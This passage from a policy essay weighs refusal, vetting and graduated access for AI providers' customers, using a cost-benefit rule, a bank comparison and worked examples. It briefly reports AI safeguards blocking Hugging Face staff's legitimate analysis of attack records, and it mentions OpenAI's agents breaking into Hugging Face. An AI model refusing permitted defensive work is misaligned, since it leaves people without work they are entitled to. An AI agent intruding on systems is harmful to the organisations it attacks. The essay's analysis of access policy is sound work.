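The rule can also recommend admitting a firm that the provider knows to be criminal, which looks absurd. If safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the harm and G is $8 million, a malicious firm does $2 million of harm as a customer and an expected $4.8 million if refused. But the recommendation is right only if admission keeps the firm from using the other model, and a criminal might well use both. If the firm would use the other model in any case, refusal doesn't cause the harm done there, and d × G drops out of the rule. In the first case, refusal would then save $25,000 instead of $13,000, and the provider should refuse.

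Vetting also changes p. Suppose 100 firms apply, three of them are malicious, and the other figures are the same as in the first case. Admitting everyone unchecked causes $2.4 million of extra harm, while refusing everyone costs the 97 honest firms $1.94 million. Vetting all 100 costs $500,000. If vetting catches two of the three malicious firms and rejects no honest ones, the third does $800,000 of extra harm, for a total of $1.3 million, which makes vetting the best choice. If it catches only one, the total is $2.1 million and refusing everyone is cheaper. A provider that cannot tell good applicants from bad ones has a reasonable case for refusing the whole category.

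### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

Substitutes matter in both industries, but they differ in quality. Another bank or a courier can still get a criminal's money to Nairobi, perhaps more slowly or at a higher price. A refused AI customer may have to use a weaker model, and the gap changes with every release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. By the end of that month, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had tested another developer's model and found similar ability, with a score of 71.4 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks against 68.6 per cent for Mythos. The paper argues that restrictions still gain time against particular attacks on particular products but do less to contain the general ability. In the rule's terms, G can approach H within weeks if the second model's developer will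 serve the applicant.

One customer can do much more harm with an AI model than with a bank account. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites an estimate by United Nations officials that money laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4 per cent of the world economy. But that total is spread over a great many accounts, and Harbour Remit, which sends $2.4 million a year, could not launder more than that without a visible change in its business. The size of an AI customer's bill does not limit the damage the customer can do. A bank can also freeze an account with the money still in it, whereas an AI provider that closes an account cannot take back an attack program the model has already written.

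AI providers should be able to monitor customers better than banks can. Money laundering has no direct victim, so it can go unnoticed for longer than card fraud, whereas a hospital soon notices that somebody has locked its files. A provider can also block a request before any harm occurs, while a bank often sees only the proceeds of a crime already committed. However, banks keep readable records and know what business to expect from a customer. An AI provider that has agreed not to read a customer's prompts gives up part of its advantage.

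The two industries differ most in who bears the consequences of a mistake. *Banks explore new data techniques to tackle money laundering* mentions fines of $600 million for US Bank and $630 million for Deutsche Bank. Outside sanctions and export controls, the United States seems to have no similar system of penalties for an AI provider that accepts the wrong customer. AI providers may therefore give too little weight to the harm a customer might do, while banks may give it too much.

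Neither bears the harm a refused customer does elsewhere, or an honest applicant's loss. Suppose an AI provider bears a tenth of the harm done with its own model, through lawsuits and lost reputation. In the first case, its costs are $7,000, made up of $2,000 for its share of the expected harm and $5,000 for vetting. It will refuse a firm that brings in less than that, even though under the rule it should admit the firm. In the second case, where safeguards are weaker, its costs are $10,000. It will accept a firm that brings in $15,000, even though under the rule it should refuse. Providers that follow their own interests will tend to turn away small honest customers and keep large risky ones, much as Harbour Remit's bank did when it kept Meridian.

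*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the same conflict in decisions about releasing models. Controlled access protects a developer's subscription income and its hold over customers, whether or not it makes anybody safer. But a developer may release a model too freely if doing so undercuts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people. A provider's preference is therefore poor evidence for either policy.

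Competition helps honest applicants in both industries, because a firm wrongly refused by one supplier can try another. There are far fewer leading AI providers than banks, so mistaken refusals by two of them can do a lot of damage. Competition can also weaken safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging their own risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, let it reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A bank would struggle to justify weaker checks to its regulator on the grounds that a competitor had none.

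This makes G partly a result of the providers' own choices. Two providers could each admit a dangerous customer because each correctly believes the other would have done so.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a 1 per cent chance of $10 million in harm as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of $100 billion. A society might reasonably refuse to treat them as equal, particularly if the larger harm would be irreversible. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' safety policies most often covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nobody has a good record of past cases from which to estimate p or H for a biological attack.

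Developers rarely put such numbers in writing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they usually set limits on a model's capabilities, whereas established risk standards start from an explicit level of tolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero on whether it states risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. A provider that tried to use the rule would have to invent most of the inputs, as in the examples here.

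Deterrence is missing too. If criminals know that a provider checks identities and reads suspicious traffic, fewer of them will apply, and p will fall for the remaining applicants. But p describes the applicants a provider gets under its present rules, so it might rise as soon as those rules are relaxed.

A customer can also copy a model, as Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing. The customer keeps the copy after losing the account, and if they publish it, G rises for every applicant the provider later refuses. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats copying as a separate problem from misuse. A developer needs controls on how people use a model, and other controls to stop them from modifying or reproducing it, because a copy comes without the controls on use.

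Finally, refusal can gain time for defenders, even if every attacker eventually finds a substitute. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access puts protection in place before an attacker gets a similar model and before the early-access period ends:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × t))

Here μ is the defender's speed and λ the attacker's, both in expected successes per year, and t is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95), a one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it works 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one barely helps. These speeds are illustrative, and Commey points out that nobody has measured the real ones.

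The gain also depends on who gets access in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers and defenders over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, build, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to exploit the flaw, after finding it directly or working backwards from the repair. The attacker keeps this shorter route whether both sides get a better AI model at once or neither does. In the paper's analysis, only early access for the defender creates a protective gap. Mozilla, for instance, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of that AI model.

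Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But their reasoning is still an argument against refusing a whole category that contains both attackers and defenders, because the defenders who could use the time gained would also be refused access.

### The case for blanket refusal

A blanket refusal makes sense when nothing an applicant could show would change the decision. This is the best argument for Anthropic's ownership rule. An applicant may prove that it has good security and honest managers, but neither protects against orders from a foreign state, so vetting would cost money without changing p.

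Refusal also makes sense when the possible harm is so great that even a good check leaves too much risk. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, would deny access by default to models that give poorly funded hackers the abilities of a state, or that find and exploit flaws so quickly that the usual process of reporting and repairing them breaks down. A few carefully chosen defenders would still get access. The report also suggests that the model's owner, perhaps a government, could use the model to test other organisations' systems without giving them access to it.

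The argument for restricting less extreme models is that obstacles stop or slow most people. Jaya Baloo, the operations and security chief at the security company Aisle, opposes such restrictions but set out the case for them in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* State hackers already have advanced skills, so the main worry is the much larger group who could acquire them from a model. Restrictions make that harder and slower, even if they don't stop the most determined attackers. A provider could therefore fail to keep out the Chinese developers but still keep out thousands of amateurs.

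Supporters of refusal can also dispute the claim that refused attackers go elsewhere. Williams and colleagues argue that when a rival's equally capable model already has weak safeguards, a company can weaken its own without adding to misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They were writing about safeguards, but admitting a risky customer raises the same issues. For example, an attacker might use an open-weight model for the steps that Claude blocks and Claude for the steps it does better.

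Small increases in risk can also add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two ways of measuring marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. A developer can compare its model with a world that has no modern AI, or with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second method, each new model may look almost harmless while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A provider that admits customers because G is high could make the same mistake by judging each customer's added risk to be small while the total grows.

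The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* raises a moral objection as well. It calls marginal risk an excuse for building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. That laboratory would still be to blame even if others were equally careless. The objection is persuasive about blame, and may matter in court, but it doesn't settle which policy leads to less harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though no single one could have prevented the illness by taking precautions.

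### The case for graduated access

Graduated access lets a provider change its mind about a customer. Shevlane argued that developers cannot publish just enough information about a model to permit only good uses, because people learn either too little to use it or enough to do whatever they like. Letting people use the model on the developer's own computers avoids this problem, because the developer can restrict certain uses, monitor activity and remove an ability that proves dangerous. A provider can likewise give a firm limited access at first and withdraw it when something goes wrong, so it does not have to predict whether the firm will always behave well.

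Refusal may also delay defenders more than attackers. Commey compares how quickly each group finds an adequate substitute for a restricted model. At the paper's illustrative rates, 61 per cent of sophisticated attackers would have one after a year, but only 50 per cent of defenders. This is plausible when the attacker is a state agency that can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, and the defender is a small hospital that can do neither. It is less plausible when the attackers are amateurs, who have few alternatives, and in Commey's model tighter control is better when their misuse is severe. The paper compares controlled access with publishing a model's files, so it supports the general point about delay more than any particular policy on customers.

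Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, faced such a delay when its staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Commey, safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence in-house. No provider had refused Hugging Face as a customer, but the effect was the same. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens, but the case shows that L can be highest during an emergency, when a firm has no time to apply for special access.

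*Asymmetry by Design* uses the term "offensive overhang" for the wider danger that attackers obtain an ability, by theft or from an open model, while defenders are still waiting for permission. Baloo thinks this happened in the 1990s, when government restrictions on exporting encryption software mainly delayed defenders. Security teams are short of staff and have to go through procurement, and small teams have the most to gain from a tool that does some of the work. Aisle depends on such tools, so Baloo has an interest in wide access, as do the companies that sell access.

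OpenAI, one of those companies, argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to verify applicants by objective criteria and give more access to those who provided more evidence. But it also warned that its more permissive models might come with limits where it could not see how customers used them, for example under zero data retention or through another company's platform. Such limits would follow from the rule, because when m falls, a provider needs a lower p or a smaller H to justify admission.

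The strength of the case for refusal depends on an honest estimate of what refusal prevents. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers whether new defences could keep up, and states what remains uncertain. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left out or only partly covered some of these steps. Their conclusion that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws is now out of date, because such models can write working attacks. The method is still useful, but they warned that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

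Graduated access also has drawbacks. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that tiers are complicated to run, can slow down legitimate defenders and may widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. They also leave a private company to decide who deserves trust. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give that job to regulators. A regulator could consider L and G, which a provider has little reason to count. But it might be as cautious as the banks, because it would probably face more criticism for admitting one criminal than for refusing a hundred honest firms.

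### The rule applied to three applicants

The table applies the rule to Tern Systems (the Auckland software company with a Chinese parent), Brackwater Security (the small testing firm in Bristol), and an invented biology laboratory that develops drugs. Tern and the laboratory each have two columns because they could receive some kinds of help but not others.

| | Tern: ordinary model | Tern: strongest hacking model | Brackwater: penetration testing | Laboratory: drug development | Laboratory: pandemic pathogens |
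|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of malice (p) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Unmonitored harm (H) | $1 million | $20 million | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Harm that safeguards prevent (m) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of moving elsewhere (d) | 90% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm elsewhere (G) | $500,000 | $8 million | $2 million | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Vetting cost saved (K) | $8,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
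| Loss if honest (L) | $20,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Refusal saves | $9,000 | $88,000 | $43,000 | $27,500 | $7.52 million |
| Refusal costs | $19,600 | $4,900 | $59,400 | $199,980 | $199,980 |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse | Admit | Admit | Refuse |

Anthropic's current rule denies Tern both an ordinary model and a strong hacking model. Tern should get the ordinary model, because a malicious owner could do nearly as much harm with an open-weight model. Its warehouse business has no use for the hacking model, so it would lose little by being refused that one.

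The main reason to hesitate over Tern is the risk of copying. If Anthropic admitted every harmless-looking subsidiary, a Chinese AI developer could collect Claude's answers through a hundred of them. Limiting how much each company can use would slow this down, and treating all companies with the same ultimate owner as one customer would slow it further. If Anthropic could not trace the owners reliably, the blanket rule would look better. Export controls could also require Anthropic to refuse a customer even when a cost-benefit rule favoured access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that the US order of June 2026 might be only the first of its kind.

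Brackwater qualifies even with mediocre safeguards, because penetration testing is its whole business and refusal would cost it a lot. But p must include the chance that someone steals a tester's login. If poor account security raised p to 2 per cent, refusal would save $81,000 and cost $58,800, so refusal would become the better choice. The provider could then ask for managed devices, which lower p, or restrict the firm to named clients' systems, which lowers H. If the restriction cut H to $4 million, refusal would save only $21,000, and the provider could admit Brackwater despite the higher risk of theft.

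The tiers in *Asymmetry by Design* fit Brackwater badly. The paper would put small security companies in the middle tier, where a model writes sample attack code for a flaw but does not plan a detailed attack on a specified target. Brackwater's clients pay it to attack a specified target, with their permission. A provider would do better to check that permission than to forbid the work.

A single decision about the laboratory as a customer would be a mistake, because drug development easily passes the test and help with pandemic pathogens clearly fails it. *BioTIER* (2026), which measures whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends a similar division. Models would withhold the most dangerous material from almost everyone, and developers would remove it from the training data. Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them could see a second class of sensitive material,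 with some limits remaining on especially dangerous pathogens. Everything else would be open to all, because needless refusals hold up legitimate research.

The pathogen result depends heavily on guesses. With the other figures unchanged, the provider should refuse if H is above about $268 billion and admit if it is below. If the chance of malice were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, refusal would save only $95,000 even if H were $1 trillion, and the rule would admit the laboratory. No identity check can show which probability is right. A provider therefore has good reason to refuse this narrow kind of help without relying on the rule.

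*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models trained on genetic and protein sequences have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request. Because the model itself prevents no harm, the provider has to rely on outside controls, such as deciding who gets access and monitoring what they do. Even a laboratory with an excellent record might then get the model only on the provider's own computers, where the provider can still switch it off.
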